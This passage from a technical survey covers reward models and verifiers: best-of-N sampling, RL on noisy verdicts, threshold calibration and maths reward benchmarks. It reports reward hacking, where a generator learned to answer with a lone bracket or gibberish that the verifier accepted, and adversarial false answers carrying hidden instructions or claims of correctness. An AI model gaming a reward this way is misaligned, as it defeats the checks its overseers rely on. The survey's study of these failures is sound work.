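| RAMO-Llama3.1-8B | −2.8 | −4.0 | 0.49 | 1.4 |

With these averages, the formula for n* gives a crossover at around 20 draws for RAMO, around 100 for the Qwen-based model and more than a billion for the Llama-based one. So the practical importance of this warning sign depends heavily on the model. When the results are broken down by problem, 71% of cases have both a higher mean for correct responses and a larger spread for incorrect ones.

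That 71% probably overstates the danger. Very low scores can also produce a large variance, and only very high ones are a problem for best-of-N. On the answers from Llama-3-8B, most of the score distributions had a longer tail on the low side. The bell curve is also a rough fit. For MATH answers from Pythia-12B, scored with the Llama-based Skywork model, it passed a goodness-of-fit test on only 40% of problems for correct responses and 45% for incorrect ones.

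Across all problems, accuracy in fact kept rising with N. The fall appeared only in the subset that Yano and colleagues identified as having reward hacking. For that subset they propose an early-stopping rule that needs no labels. After each new response, it fits two bell curves to the scores so far and treats the higher one as correct and the lower one as incorrect. If the lower one has the larger spread, the rule calculates n* and stops once the number of draws has passed it, but never before 32. These are the results for Skywork-Qwen3-8B:

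| Draws allowed | 32 | 256 | 1,024 | 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All problems, no early stopping | 33.5% | 36.4% | 37.9% | 39.5% |
| All problems, early stopping | 33.5% | 36.1% | 37.5% | 39.4% |
| Hacked subset, no early stopping | 15.7% | 16.2% | 15.3% | 4.9% |
| Hacked subset, early stopping | 15.7% | 16.2% | 15.6% | 8.6% |

The rule's main benefit was that it needed fewer draws. At the largest budget it saved 28% of them with almost no loss of overall accuracy. In the hacked subset it recovered only about a third of the accuracy lost to the extra draws, as one would expect from a rule based on n* if the best N is much smaller than n*.

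The last column needs some caution. When someone draws 8,192 responses from a pool of 10,000, the highest-scoring one is more often than not the top-scoring response in the whole pool. The result for each problem then depends mostly on whether that one response is right, so a different pool might give a different result.

Accuracy can also fall at ordinary sampling budgets. *AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) measured best-of-N accuracy at 32, 64 and 128 draws with many reward models. With EurusPRM-Stage2, a process reward model, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 66.0% at 32 draws to 62.1% at 64 and 57.5% at 128. Accuracy also fell with EurusPRM-Stage1, on both GSM8K and MATH500. With the Llama-based Skywork model, accuracy on GSM8K stayed flat at 87% to 88%. With the paper's own verifier, which checks solutions in several rounds and can run code, accuracy on MATH500 rose from 73.8% to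 79.0%. Whether a larger N helps therefore depends on the reward model, and a developer has to measure accuracy at the N they will use.

### Training on the verdict

Instead of filtering responses every time, a developer can use the verdict as a reward and train the generator to produce acceptable responses in the first place. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. If the reward is 1 for accepted responses and 0 for rejected ones, and λ is the strength of the penalty, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to

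μ(y) · exp(reward / λ),

where μ(y) is its probability under the original model. At λ = 1, an accepted response becomes 2.7 times as likely relative to a rejected one, and at λ = 0.2 it becomes 148 times as likely. With the medium threshold in the running example, accuracy rises from 0.20 to 0.31 and then to 0.49.

As λ tends to zero, only accepted responses remain, in the same proportions as before (Proposition 4 of Dorner and colleagues). The trained model's first response then has the same distribution as the output of resampling, with an accuracy of 0.50. Training therefore removes the need to resample at each use, but it doesn't raise the verifier's precision. Dorner and colleagues offer this as an explanation for a 2025 finding by Xiong and colleagues that fine-tuning a model on its own accepted responses can compete with reinforcement learning on the same reward.

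#### A condition on Youden's J

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, reach a much more optimistic conclusion. They study GRPO, a common training method that draws a group of responses to a prompt and scores them. It then makes the responses with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely, after dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If p is the share of incorrect responses and η the learning rate, their simplest model gives

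dp/dt = −η · (J / σ) · p²(1 − p)²,

where σ is the standard deviation of the reward. The sign of Youden's J decides the direction. If J is above 0, the share of incorrect responses shrinks towards zero, and a noisy verifier only slows this down. If J is 0 the share doesn't change, and if J is negative the model gets steadily worse. The equation also gives no progress at p = 1, because a model that never produces a correct response has nothing to reinforce.

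They tested this on Python programming with Qwen2.5-3B, using 10,239 training problems and 594 validation problems. They used unit tests to get the true verdicts, then flipped verdicts at random, independently for each response. Each run had 1,410 training steps, with five runs per setting. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt.

| J | FPR | TPR | Solved after training |
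|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |

The results clearly reverse at J = 0 and collapse at J = −0.1. The claim that all verifiers with a positive J lead to the same final accuracy is still a prediction, because the noisy runs had not caught up with the clean one when training ended.

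At the same J of 0.3, false positives did more damage than false negatives. The equation explains this early in training. For a prompt with a base accuracy of 12.8%, J/σ is 1.56 for the verifier with no false positives and 0.68 for the one with no false negatives. Most responses are wrong then, so accepting wrong ones at random adds much more noise than rejecting right ones. Late in training, false negatives should do more damage, because in the theory the remaining error shrinks as 1/t² without them and only as 1/t with them. Rad and colleagues cite these late rates as agreeing with their result, but the rates imply the opposite order.

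#### Random mistakes and fixed ones

The medium threshold has a J of 0.6. According to Rad and colleagues, training on it should eventually bring accuracy to 1, but according to Dorner and colleagues, it should bring accuracy to 0.50.

The two results assume different kinds of error. In the experiment with flipped verdicts, a wrong response may pass by chance but will probably fail the next time. Over many draws, each kind of wrong response earns an average reward of 0.2 and each kind of right one earns 0.8, so training can separate them. A reward model with a threshold gives the same response the same verdict every time, so a wrong response in the accept set always earns 1, as an accepted right one does, and training on that reward cannot separate them.

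J also changes as the generator learns. Once the generator writes only accepted responses, the TPR and FPR are both 1 and J is 0. Learning then stops, according to Rad and colleagues' equation. They allow for error rates that change over time, but kept the rates fixed in their experiments. With a thresholded reward model, a positive J at the start of training therefore does not guarantee that the wrong responses will disappear.

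Experiments with more realistic errors support this more cautious reading. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained models on code with test suites that let some wrong programs through, and fixed its predictions in advance. As the theory predicts, false positives did not multiply when J was above 0. But their share declined in only one of the three families tested. In the other two it stayed flat, even after twice as much training, and close to half of the undeserved reward in a run went to real bugs. The bugs were concentrated on certain tasks, which an average error rate would not reveal.

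Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, varied both the structure and the rate of the errors. They trained Qwen3-8B on 374 short Python problems and measured the average share of unit tests passed on 90 others. In the main experiment, they sometimes inverted the results for a whole group of responses. Up to an inversion rate of 20%, the score stayed within one percentage point of the 89.0% reached with clean rewards, and at 30% it was two points lower. With so few problems and runs, the results at 20% are compatible with a loss of nearly three points.

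Inverting a whole group is a mild form of noise. It exactly reverses that group's update, so at a rate of 20% the average update keeps its direction and 60% of its strength. Errors in individual responses or tests seemed to do more harm. At a rate of 10%, the best scores were 85% to 86% with these errors, compared with 89% for errors that affected the whole group, though most of these settings had only one or two runs.

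Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. Training with a 30-billion-parameter verifier gave a best score of 87.1%, and training with a 4-billion-parameter one gave 70.4%, compared with 90.0% with real tests and 48.7% before training. The smaller verifier still improved the score a lot, but it fell much further short of the real tests than any of the runs with random errors at a 10% rate. The comparison doesn't show whether this shortfall came from a higher error rate or from errors that depended on the program's content, because the two verifiers differed in both. The random errors in this study, like those of Rad and colleagues, were drawn afresh each time, so they could not reproduce the effect of a verifier that consistently misjudges the same kinds of programs.

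### When a model learns to satisfy a maths verifier

A permanent blind spot in a verifier can go unnoticed until training exposes it. *From Accuracy to Robustness* gives a clear example in mathematics. It trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on DeepScaleR, a set of maths problems with known answers, and compared ways of checking the model's answers against the key. The basic version used only rules. The hybrid versions added a small language model that rechecked any answer the rules rejected, to rescue correct answers in unusual formats.

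One of these small models was a general reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the other was the same model after further training as a verifier. The table shows their precision and TPR on answers that the rules had rejected, the share of meaningless answers (such as a lone bracket) that they accepted, and the average accuracy of the best trained generator on six maths benchmarks.

| Second opinion | Precision | TPR | Accepted empty symbols | Generator accuracy |
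|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 55.0% |
| Untrained verifier | 0.68 | 0.49 | 23.6% | 57.3% |
| Trained verifier | 0.73 | 0.62 | 29.5% | 55.6% |

Without reinforcement learning, the generator scored 41.0%. The trained verifier was better on both ordinary measures but produced the weaker generator. After about 450 training steps, the rewards it gave rose sharply while the generator's true accuracy fell steeply. GPT-4o estimated that accuracy on 1,000 training problems at each checkpoint. The generator had learned to answer with a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or with long strings of gibberish, and the verifier accepted these as matching the answer key. On a second maths dataset, Skywork-OR1, the trained verifier lowered the generator's accuracy from 58.7% to 55.5%.

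The precision and TPR in the table were accurate for the responses used to measure them, which were attempts to solve the problem and almost never a lone bracket. Training changed the generator's responses, which changed the error rates. The lone bracket was probably easy to learn because, unlike a correct answer, it works on every problem.

Proposition 4 would not have predicted such a takeover. In its limit, accepted responses keep their original proportions, so a bracket that was a million times rarer than a correct answer would stay that much rarer. The model of Rad and colleagues has no penalty for departing from the original distribution. In it, equally rewarded types of response compete, and the one that is most common at the start takes over. An accepted mistake should therefore take over if it starts out more common than any single type of correct solution, but this does not explain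 how a very rare trick came to dominate. Both models treat each prompt separately, whereas a real network applies what it learns on one prompt to all the others.

The untrained verifier accepted nearly a quarter of the empty symbols, but its generator never exploited this weakness. *From Accuracy to Robustness* suggests that the generator wasn't strong enough to find it. If so, a training run without reward hacking shows only that the generator found no exploit in that number of steps, and a stronger generator might still find one.

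The same paper tested a more direct check: attacking the verifier before using it for training. It built 13 kinds of false answer for 471 problems, including gibberish, hidden instructions and opening phrases claiming that the answer is correct. The trained verifier accepted false answers with these opening phrases 35% of the time, up from 22% before its own training. Larger size helped verifiers reject false answers but didn't guarantee it. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-72B accepted 1.2% of the false answers on average, while its maths-specialised counterpart of the same size accepted 12.0%.

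The xVerify models, which give a verdict without first writing out any reasoning, were the most resistant verifiers. The 3-billion-parameter version accepted at most about 1% of the false answers in the main categories. When it supplied the reward in a full training run, the reward stayed within 0.4 percentage points of GPT-4o's estimate throughout. Writing out reasoning before the verdict may give an attacker more to manipulate, but xVerify was also trained differently from the other verifiers, so the experiment does not show which difference made it robust.

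All these verifiers were given the correct answer and only had to check whether the response matched it. A reward model that scores a solution without the correct answer must judge whether the mathematics is right, which is harder and leaves a generator more ways to earn a high score with a wrong answer.

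## Choosing a threshold and keeping it valid

An ROC curve shows the pairs of error rates a score can achieve at different thresholds. To choose a pair, a developer can cap the FPR, maximise Youden's J, minimise the expected loss from errors, or maximise the chance of success within a sampling budget. These rules give different thresholds in the running example, where the base accuracy is 0.2.

A developer who caps the FPR chooses the threshold with the highest TPR within that cap. A cap of 0.05 leads to the strict threshold (FPR 0.04, TPR 0.40) and a cap of 0.2 to the medium one (FPR 0.20, TPR 0.80). The developer needs only labelled wrong responses to check that a threshold meets the cap. But precision also depends on base accuracy, so under the same cap, a much larger share of accepted responses is wrong on hard questions than on easy ones.

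*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* instead allows the verifier to reject only a small share of valid solutions. Within that limit, the verifier should reject as many invalid ones as possible. This suits research problems, where valid solutions are rare and an expert reads everything that passes. A 5% cap gives the lenient threshold (FPR 0.50, TPR 0.95). The expert then reads 3.1 solutions for each valid one at a base accuracy of 0.2, and 27 at a base accuracy of 0.02.

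### Costs and the slope of the curve

Suppose each false accept costs c_A and each false reject costs c_R. The expected cost per response is

cost = c_A · (1 − π) · FPR + c_R · π · (1 − TPR).

Lowering the threshold slightly raises the FPR by a small amount d and the TPR by T′ · d, where T′ is the slope of the ROC curve at that point. The extra false accepts cost c_A · (1 − π) · d, and the avoided false rejects save c_R · π · T′ · d. Lowering the threshold pays as long as the saving is larger. On a concave curve, the best place to stop is therefore where

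T′ = ((1 − π) / π) · (c_A / c_R).

The example's curve consists of straight segments, so the best threshold is the corner where the slope drops past this value. With equal costs the value is 4. The slope is 10 up to the strict threshold and 2.5 after it, so the strict threshold is best. If a false reject costs four times as much as a false accept, the value is 1 and the medium threshold is best. The total costs for 1,000 responses confirm this, with a false accept costing 1:

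| Threshold | False reject costs 1 | False reject costs 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reject everything | 200 | 800 |
| Strict | 152 | 512 |
| Medium | 200 | 320 |
| Lenient | 410 | 440 |
| Accept everything | 800 | 800 |

J is also largest at the medium threshold, because J peaks where the slope passes 1. Maximising J therefore minimises expected loss if a false reject is (1 − π)/π times as bad as a false accept. This ratio is 1 at a base accuracy of 0.5, 4 at 0.2 and 49 at 0.02. The rule is convenient because it doesn't require estimating how bad each error is, but the implied ratio may be far from the real one.

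The best threshold can also differ between questions even when the two kinds of error are weighted the same way on each. If they are weighted equally, the medium threshold is best at a base accuracy of 0.5. At a base accuracy of 0.02, the slope would have to be 49, which this curve never reaches, so it is best to reject everything.

If the score is a calibrated probability that the response is correct, the rule is to accept a response when its score is above c_A / (c_A + c_R), which has the same form as the earlier cut-off for late acceptances. This threshold is 0.5 when the two errors are equally bad and 0.2 when a false reject is four times as bad as a false accept. The same threshold applies to every question, but it works only if the probabilities are calibrated on each question.

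### How the number of draws changes the choice

A fixed penalty for each error suits a system that judges each response once. If the system can resample, a false reject only means drawing again, as long as draws remain. In the earlier table of success within N draws, the best choice is no filter for one draw, the medium threshold for four and the strict threshold for sixteen. The strict threshold overtakes the medium one at ten draws.

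A system that draws one response at a time can do better still by lowering its threshold as the draws run out. It should accept a response if the chance that it is correct is higher than the chance of success with the remaining draws. On the last draw, no others remain, so the system accepts any response. On the second-to-last draw, the chance of success with the remaining draw is 20%, so the system accepts responses from the top two score bands, where 71% and 38% are correct.

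Working backwards in this way, a system with sixteen draws applies the strict threshold to the first twelve, the medium threshold to the next three and no threshold to the last. This raises its chance of success from 0.61 to 0.64. With four draws, the chance rises from 0.39 to 0.41. These gains are small, and they require knowing the share of correct responses in each band for the question at hand.

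Iyengar (October 2026) used the patch-scoring model described earlier to filter single attempts at fixing real software issues from the SWE-bench Verified set. Without the filter, one attempt fixed 32.5% of the issues. Rejecting patches that scored below 0.5 lowered this to 25.1%, so the filter rejected nearly a quarter of the correct patches. It also rejected wrong patches, but that doesn't raise the percentage fixed, because a wrong patch and no patch both count as failures.

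### Choosing from a labelled pilot

Iyengar's planner, SPLIT, picks the threshold using data from a pilot with several attempts at each task, all scored and labelled for correctness. It estimates from these data how base accuracy, TPR and FPR vary together across tasks. It then uses the success formula to predict the result for each threshold on a short list, and picks the one with the best predicted result for the given number of attempts.

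On SWE-bench Verified, the options were no threshold or a threshold of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. The planner used half of the issues as its pilot and was tested on the other half. It chose no threshold for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two and a stricter one for four or more, the same order as in the running example. The table shows how far each method fell short of the best choice in hindsight, averaged over budgets from 1 to 16 attempts.

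| Method | Shortfall (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Planner, error rates differ between issues | 0.33 |
| Planner, one pair of error rates for all issues | 2.36 |
| Fixed threshold of 0.5 | 2.62 |
| No filter | 3.58 |

With a single pair of error rates, the planner was hardly better than the fixed threshold, partly because it wrongly selected the strictest threshold at 16 attempts. The verifier accepts patches more readily on easy issues, so an average TPR probably overstates the share of correct patches that pass on hard issues and makes a strict threshold look better than it is.

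The planner can choose well even when its forecasts are inaccurate, because an error that affects all the options equally leaves their order unchanged. In a simulation on MATH problems that also varied the generators and the number of verifier calls, the largest forecast error among the options averaged 11 points, but the planner's choices fell only 0.54 points short of the best option. Iyengar also proves a bound on this shortfall, but for a typical setting with 70 pilot tasks and 70 test tasks the bound is 60 points, so the evidence for the planner comes from the experiments.

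A threshold may not be the best way to use the score. On SWE-bench Verified, returning the highest-scoring patch beat all three thresholds at every budget, by 4.4 points at 16 attempts. The threshold system picks at random among the accepted patches, regardless of their scores.

On the GPQA science questions, however, the answer with the highest combined score from many verifiers was right about 43% of the time, while a random pick from the answers that a single judge call had accepted was right 46% to 49% of the time. A pilot can also show which of these two methods works better. A threshold also lets the system return no answer, which matters when wrong answers do harm.

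### A cap on false rejections

A threshold from a pilot is only a best estimate. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* instead sets thresholds with a stated confidence, using the 100 valid Putnam solutions mentioned earlier. Its scores count votes against a solution, so a high score is bad, unlike a reward model's. With τ as the cap and δ as the accepted risk of exceeding it, the procedure is:

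1. Score the 100 valid solutions and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
2. Find the smallest k for which Σ C(100, j) · (1 − τ)^j · τ^(100−j) ≤ δ, where the sum runs from j = k to 100.
3. Use the kth lowest score as the threshold, and reject only solutions that score strictly above it.

The sum is the chance that at least k of the 100 scores fall within the lowest 1 − τ of all scores that valid solutions get. The threshold can break the cap only if that happens, so the risk is at most δ. For a 5% cap and δ = 0.10, the risk is 11.8% at k = 98 and 3.7% at k = 99, so k is 99. For a 10% cap, k is 95. This bound holds for any distribution of scores, provided that later valid solutions come from the same source as the original 100.

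The test set had 50 valid and 58 invalid solutions to other Putnam problems. One score was the number of times, out of 16, that a language model rejected the whole solution. For the other, the model proposed specific errors and voted 16 times on each, and the score was the highest vote count for any one error.

| Cap | Score | Reject at | Valid rejected | Invalid rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Whole-solution votes | never | 0 of 50 | 0 of 58 |
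| 5% | Votes on proposed errors | 16 votes | 2 of 50 | 45 of 58 |
| 10% | Whole-solution votes | 15 or more | 1 of 50 | 17 of 58 |
| 10% | Votes on proposed errors | 15 or more | 3 of 50 | 47 of 58 |

Whole-solution votes were too coarse for the 5% cap. At least two of the hundred valid solutions had all 16 votes against them, which put the threshold at the maximum score of 16, so the verifier could not reject any solution. Breaking ties at random would let it reject some of the solutions with 16 votes against them, but without regard to whether they were valid.

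The paper's main comparison uses thresholds chosen on the test solutions themselves. With such a threshold, whole-solution voting rejected 38% of the invalid solutions at the 5% cap, while the held-out threshold rejected none. Some of this difference arises because a guarantee requires a safety margin. But thresholds chosen on the test data also fit chance patterns that won't carry over to new solutions.

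The test is too small to confirm the 5% cap on its own, since 2 rejections out of 50 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 14%. The 50 valid solutions also came from the competition's official archive, so the guarantee covers valid proofs written by models, which the verifier has to judge in practice, only if they get scores similar to those of the archive solutions.

The same procedure can cap the FPR if it uses labelled wrong responses instead of valid solutions and, for a reward model, reverses the order of the scores. With 100 wrong responses, a 5% cap and the same δ, the threshold may accept at most one of them.

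### A cap on errors among accepted answers

Users usually care most about the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which is one minus precision. This share is harder to cap than either error rate. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) expresses a cap of α as a running total. Each accepted wrong answer adds 1 − α, each accepted right answer subtracts α, and the cap holds when the total is zero or less. With α = 0.2, four right answers offset one wrong one.

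Lowering the threshold never lowers the FPR, but it can raise or lower the error rate among accepted responses. In the earlier example with ten responses, the two with the highest scores are correct, the third is wrong, and the next two are correct. The error rate is therefore 0% after two accepted responses, 33% after three, 25% after four and 20% after five. The most lenient threshold that meets a 20% cap accepts five responses, but it may meet the cap only by luck.

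Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, show how often such luck fails to hold. They used two language models' uncertainty about their own answers as the score, on conversational questions (CoQA) and medical multiple-choice questions (MedMCQA). They set a 15% cap and randomly split the data into calibration and test sets 100 times. The ranges below cover the four combinations of model and dataset.

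| Rule | Splits that broke the cap | Answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Most lenient threshold that meets the cap on calibration data | 61–72% | 56–67% |
| Lin and Dong's rule | 7–14% | 43–62% |
| Exact 95% confidence bound on the error rate | 1–3% | 35–55% |

The first rule's error rate exceeded the cap in most splits, though usually not by much, since it averaged 16% to 17%. Lin and Dong's rule adds a small safety margin and also requires every stricter threshold to meet the cap. In the ten-response example, this requirement would stop it after two responses. Their proof that the rule meets the cap holds only as the calibration set grows without limit. On CoQA, the rule's error rate exceeded the cap in 26% of splits with 100 calibration labels and in 12% with 1,500. The confidence bound is the safer choice, but it lowers the share of answers accepted by about seven percentage points.

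The published guarantee for an earlier method, Linear Expectation Constraints, can fail. The method picks the most lenient threshold at which the running total is −1 or lower. Wang, Ye and colleagues constructed a score distribution for which they could calculate the method's error rate exactly. With 25 calibration examples and a 20% cap, the rate was 20.8%. The excess is tiny, but it shows that meeting the constraint on the calibration data doesn't guarantee that the error rate stays within the cap.

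Their own method first uses separate data to certify a safe threshold with some margin, then lowers it by a limited number of steps. Its guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration sets, so the threshold a user gets may still let the error rate exceed the cap. The method can also be very cautious. With a 20% cap and Qwen2.5-32B on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, it accepted 78% of the answers at an error rate of 8%. The earlier method accepted nearly all of them at 16%, which is also within the cap.

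With the 7-billion-parameter version on TriviaQA, a trivia test, the new method accepted only 0.4% of answers. The earlier method accepted 35%, with an error rate just under 20%. Learn then Test, an older approach, bounds the error rate of the chosen threshold itself with high probability, and it accepted more answers than the new method in 51 of 60 comparisons. Learn then Test therefore seems the better default for most users.

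#### When no threshold will do

Some caps are out of reach for any method. Let μ be the error rate before filtering and A the share of answers that the verifier rejects. At best, every rejected answer is wrong. The accepted answers may contain at most α(1 − A) errors, so

μ ≤ A + α(1 − A), which gives A ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α).

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, recommends calculating this minimum before any calibration. In the running example μ is 0.8, so a 10% cap means rejecting at least 78% of the responses, even if the score separates correct from incorrect responses perfectly. No threshold meets the cap with the example's actual score, because precision never exceeds 0.71.

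Kotte tested 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and cap, with six open models and caps of up to 20%. Three statistical methods certified a threshold in only 51, 72 and 80 of them. Most of the failures came from high base error rates. On NQ Open, a set of factual questions, the models were wrong 80% of the time, and no method certified a threshold. The certified thresholds were reliable on new data from the same source. Over five random splits, each method exceeded the cap only once in several hundred cases.

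The thresholds were not reliable on other data. Kotte calibrated them on one dataset and applied them to another, for example calibrating on trivia questions and testing on NQ Open. The error rate among accepted answers exceeded the 10% cap in 14 of 16 transfers. Adjusting the threshold after each accepted answer didn't help at any of seven step sizes. The test was severe because the models' base error rates on the new datasets were 40% to 84%, so any method would have had to reject at least a third of the answers to meet the cap.

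A monitor that also received labels for rejected answers never exceeded the cap in these 16 transfers, because it accepted answers only when it could certify the result. On data where the cap was achievable, it still accepted 65% to 97% of the answers. Kotte proves that labels on accepted answers alone can't provide such a guarantee if the data can change arbitrarily. With only those labels, a system that has stopped accepting answers can't learn whether later ones are good enough unless it accepts some.

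### When the generator changes

Replacing the generator is a common way for a threshold to go out of date. In Iyengar's comparison of 19 reward models, described earlier, 16 accepted the larger generator's wrong answers more often at a fixed threshold. A split at least that uneven would arise by chance only about 0.4% of the time. When the threshold was set separately for each generator to give a TPR of 90%, only 9 accepted the larger generator's wrong answers more often.

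A general rise in scores is enough to cause this. In the earlier example of two bell curves of equal width, correct responses score on average 1.5 standard deviations higher than incorrect ones. A threshold 1.75 standard deviations above the incorrect mean has an FPR of 4% and a TPR of 40%, like the strict threshold. If a new generator's responses all score half a standard deviation higher, right or wrong, the FPR rises to 10.6% and the TPR to 60%. The AUC stays the same, so the change wouldn't show up in a benchmark that reports only the AUC. Raising the threshold by half a standard deviation restores the old rates.

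Setting the TPR to 90% for each generator requires labelled correct answers from each new generator. It also fixes only the TPR, so the FPR of any one reward model may still change between generators.

The acceptance rate is a convenient warning signal because measuring it requires no labels. In the bell-curve example with a base accuracy of 0.2, the rise in scores increases the share of accepted responses from 11% to 20% and lowers precision from 0.71 to 0.59. The acceptance rate would also reach 20% if the error rates stayed the same and base accuracy rose to 0.45, but precision would then rise to 0.89. A labelled sample of accepted responses can distinguish the two cases. Estimating how many correct responses the verifier rejects also requires labelled rejected responses.

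What a developer has to measure again depends on what changed:

| Change | New measurements |
|---|---|
| New generator, or further training of the old one | Base accuracy, TPR and FPR, with new labels |
| New reward model, judge or judge prompt | TPR and FPR, by rescoring old labelled responses |
| New mix of questions | Base accuracy, TPR and FPR, with new labels |
| New costs or sampling budget | None, but choose the threshold again |

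The generator changes at every step of reinforcement learning. In the earlier example, error rates measured before training did not predict that the generator would learn to answer with a single bracket. A developer who trains on a verifier's verdicts therefore needs to label new outputs periodically during the run.

Old pilot data can also mislead in the other direction. Iyengar used the oldest of 175 software agents to forecast how many SWE-bench issues at least one of the later agents would solve. When the pilot was small, every forecasting method predicted far too few because the later agents were much stronger.

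### Using the score only to decide what to check

If an exact check exists but uses a lot of resources, such as a large hidden test suite, the reward model can decide which responses to check first instead of giving the verdict. If it gives a wrong response a high score, the system wastes a check but never returns that response. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* studies how to find a response that passes using the fewest total resources.

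Let g be the cost of generating and scoring a response, v the cost of an exact check, and K the expected total cost of the search. Checking a response that has a chance h of passing costs v and saves h · K of further search on average. It is therefore worthwhile if h is above v / K. A new draw costs g, which has to equal the average gain from having one more response to consider:

g = E[max(h · K − v, 0)].

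This equation determines K, so someone who knows how the chance of passing depends on the score can calculate the best threshold. In the running example with g = 1 and v = 10, checking only responses above the medium threshold costs 26.3 on average, compared with 26.5 for the strict threshold and 55 for checking every response. If a check costs 30, the strict threshold is better, with an average cost of 55 compared with 66 for the medium one.

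Nobody knows these chances for a new question. The paper's algorithm, ADAP, works in rounds without a threshold. In each round it generates new responses, adds them to a pool of unchecked ones, ranks the pool by score and checks the top few. The number of responses it generates and the number it checks both increase from round to round until a response passes. Because ADAP uses only the order of scores within a question, it isn't affected by the offsets between questions that make a shared threshold unreliable.

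The main theorem bounds ADAP's expected cost at 154 times the lowest possible cost for someone who knows all the probabilities, assuming that a higher score never means a lower chance of passing. A factor of 154 is too large to be useful in practice, but the bound holds for easy and hard questions alike. The paper also proves that, without some assumption about how scores relate to correctness, no algorithm can have such a guarantee for every ratio of checking cost to generation cost.

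The experiments give a better idea of how much work is needed in practice. They used problems from HMMT, a school mathematics competition, where the exact check compared the answer with the published one, and programming problems from LiveCodeBench, where it ran hidden tests. Generating and scoring a response counted as 1 unit of work and a check as 10. The fixed plan in the table always generates a set number of responses and checks a set number of the top-ranked ones.

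| | HMMT | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 27 | 83 |
| ADAP: responses generated, on average | 274 | 140 |
| ADAP: checks, on average | 155 | 61 |
| ADAP: success rate | 100% | 100% |
| Best fixed plan at the same cost: success rate | 74.4% | 88.0% |

A fixed plan that always succeeded used 2.9 times as much compute as ADAP on HMMT and 5.5 times as much on LiveCodeBench. ADAP's advantage comes from stopping early on easy problems. A plan that sorted the problems into five classes by their known pass rates and set a separate compute limit for each class used about as much compute as ADAP. On HMMT, ADAP still checked more than half of its generated responses, so the reward model's ranking saved fewer checks there than on the programming problems.

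The 100% success rate follows from the design, because ADAP keeps searching until a response passes and the experiments included only problems with at least one correct response in the sample, which excluded 33 of the 60 HMMT problems. On a question that the generator never gets right, ADAP would generate and check responses forever, so a real system also needs a limit on how much it generates and checks.

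## How well reward models judge maths with a checkable final answer

An answer key makes it easy to count a reward model's mistakes, but published tests measure different kinds. Some check whether a correct solution scores higher than one wrong solution to the same problem, and the share of these pairs that the model ranks correctly is its AUC within questions. Harder tests check whether the correct solution outscores several wrong ones, which is closer to best-of-N. Few tests measure the TPR and FPR of verdicts on single responses, which are needed to choose a threshold.

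A reward model that judges 95% of pairs correctly could still fail to rank the correct solution first on up to 45% of problems when that solution faces nine similar wrong ones. This is because it would make an average of 0.45 mistakes over the nine comparisons. Even a perfect score on either kind of ranking test doesn't guarantee that one threshold will work across problems, as the earlier example with two questions showed.

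### RewardBench and RewardMATH

*RewardBench* (2024) was the first widely used benchmark for reward models. Each item has a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. In its maths part, a person wrote the correct solution and GPT-4 wrote the incorrect one. Many reward models soon scored above 95%.

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, argued that these scores were unreliable and built a harder test called RewardMATH. Each problem comes from MATH500 and has one correct solution, which GPT-4 rewrote from the human one, and nine incorrect solutions generated by a mix of 14 language models. A reward model passes a problem only if it scores the correct solution above all nine others, so guessing would pass 10%. Most reward models at the time scored about 30% or less.

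*AceMath* (2024), a paper on a family of maths models, lists scores on both tests. The third column below shows the lowest score a model could get on RewardMATH if each of the nine wrong solutions to a problem were as easy to reject as the single one in RewardBench. This minimum is one minus nine times the model's error rate on RewardBench's pairs.

| Model | RewardBench maths | Lowest possible with nine similar | RewardMATH |
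|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 98.7% | 88% | 20.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9% | 72% | 22.2% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 94.9% | 54% | 37.3% |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B | 78.5% | 0% | 51.3% |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 72.5% | 0% | 26.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B | 96.0% | 64% | 68.5% |
| AceMath-72B-RM | 97.1% | 74% | 68.9% |

The larger number of alternatives can't explain the drop for the three general-purpose reward models at the top, so the solutions must have become harder to tell apart. People skip steps, so human solutions tend to be shorter and less detailed than machine-written ones. A reward model that scores shorter, less detailed solutions higher can get nearly every RewardBench pair right without checking any mathematics. RewardMATH removes most of that cue because language models wrote all ten solutions.

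The project page for *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* states that about 20% of the annotations in PRM800K, the dataset behind RewardBench's maths section, are incorrect. If this means that a fifth of the "wrong" solutions are right, a model that judged only correctness would score about 90%. Scores of 95% to 99% would then suggest that the models relied on something other than correctness.

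The Skywork process reward model shows the opposite pattern, scoring low on RewardBench and fairly high on RewardMATH. *AceMath* suggests that the model gives human solutions lower scores because they skip steps.

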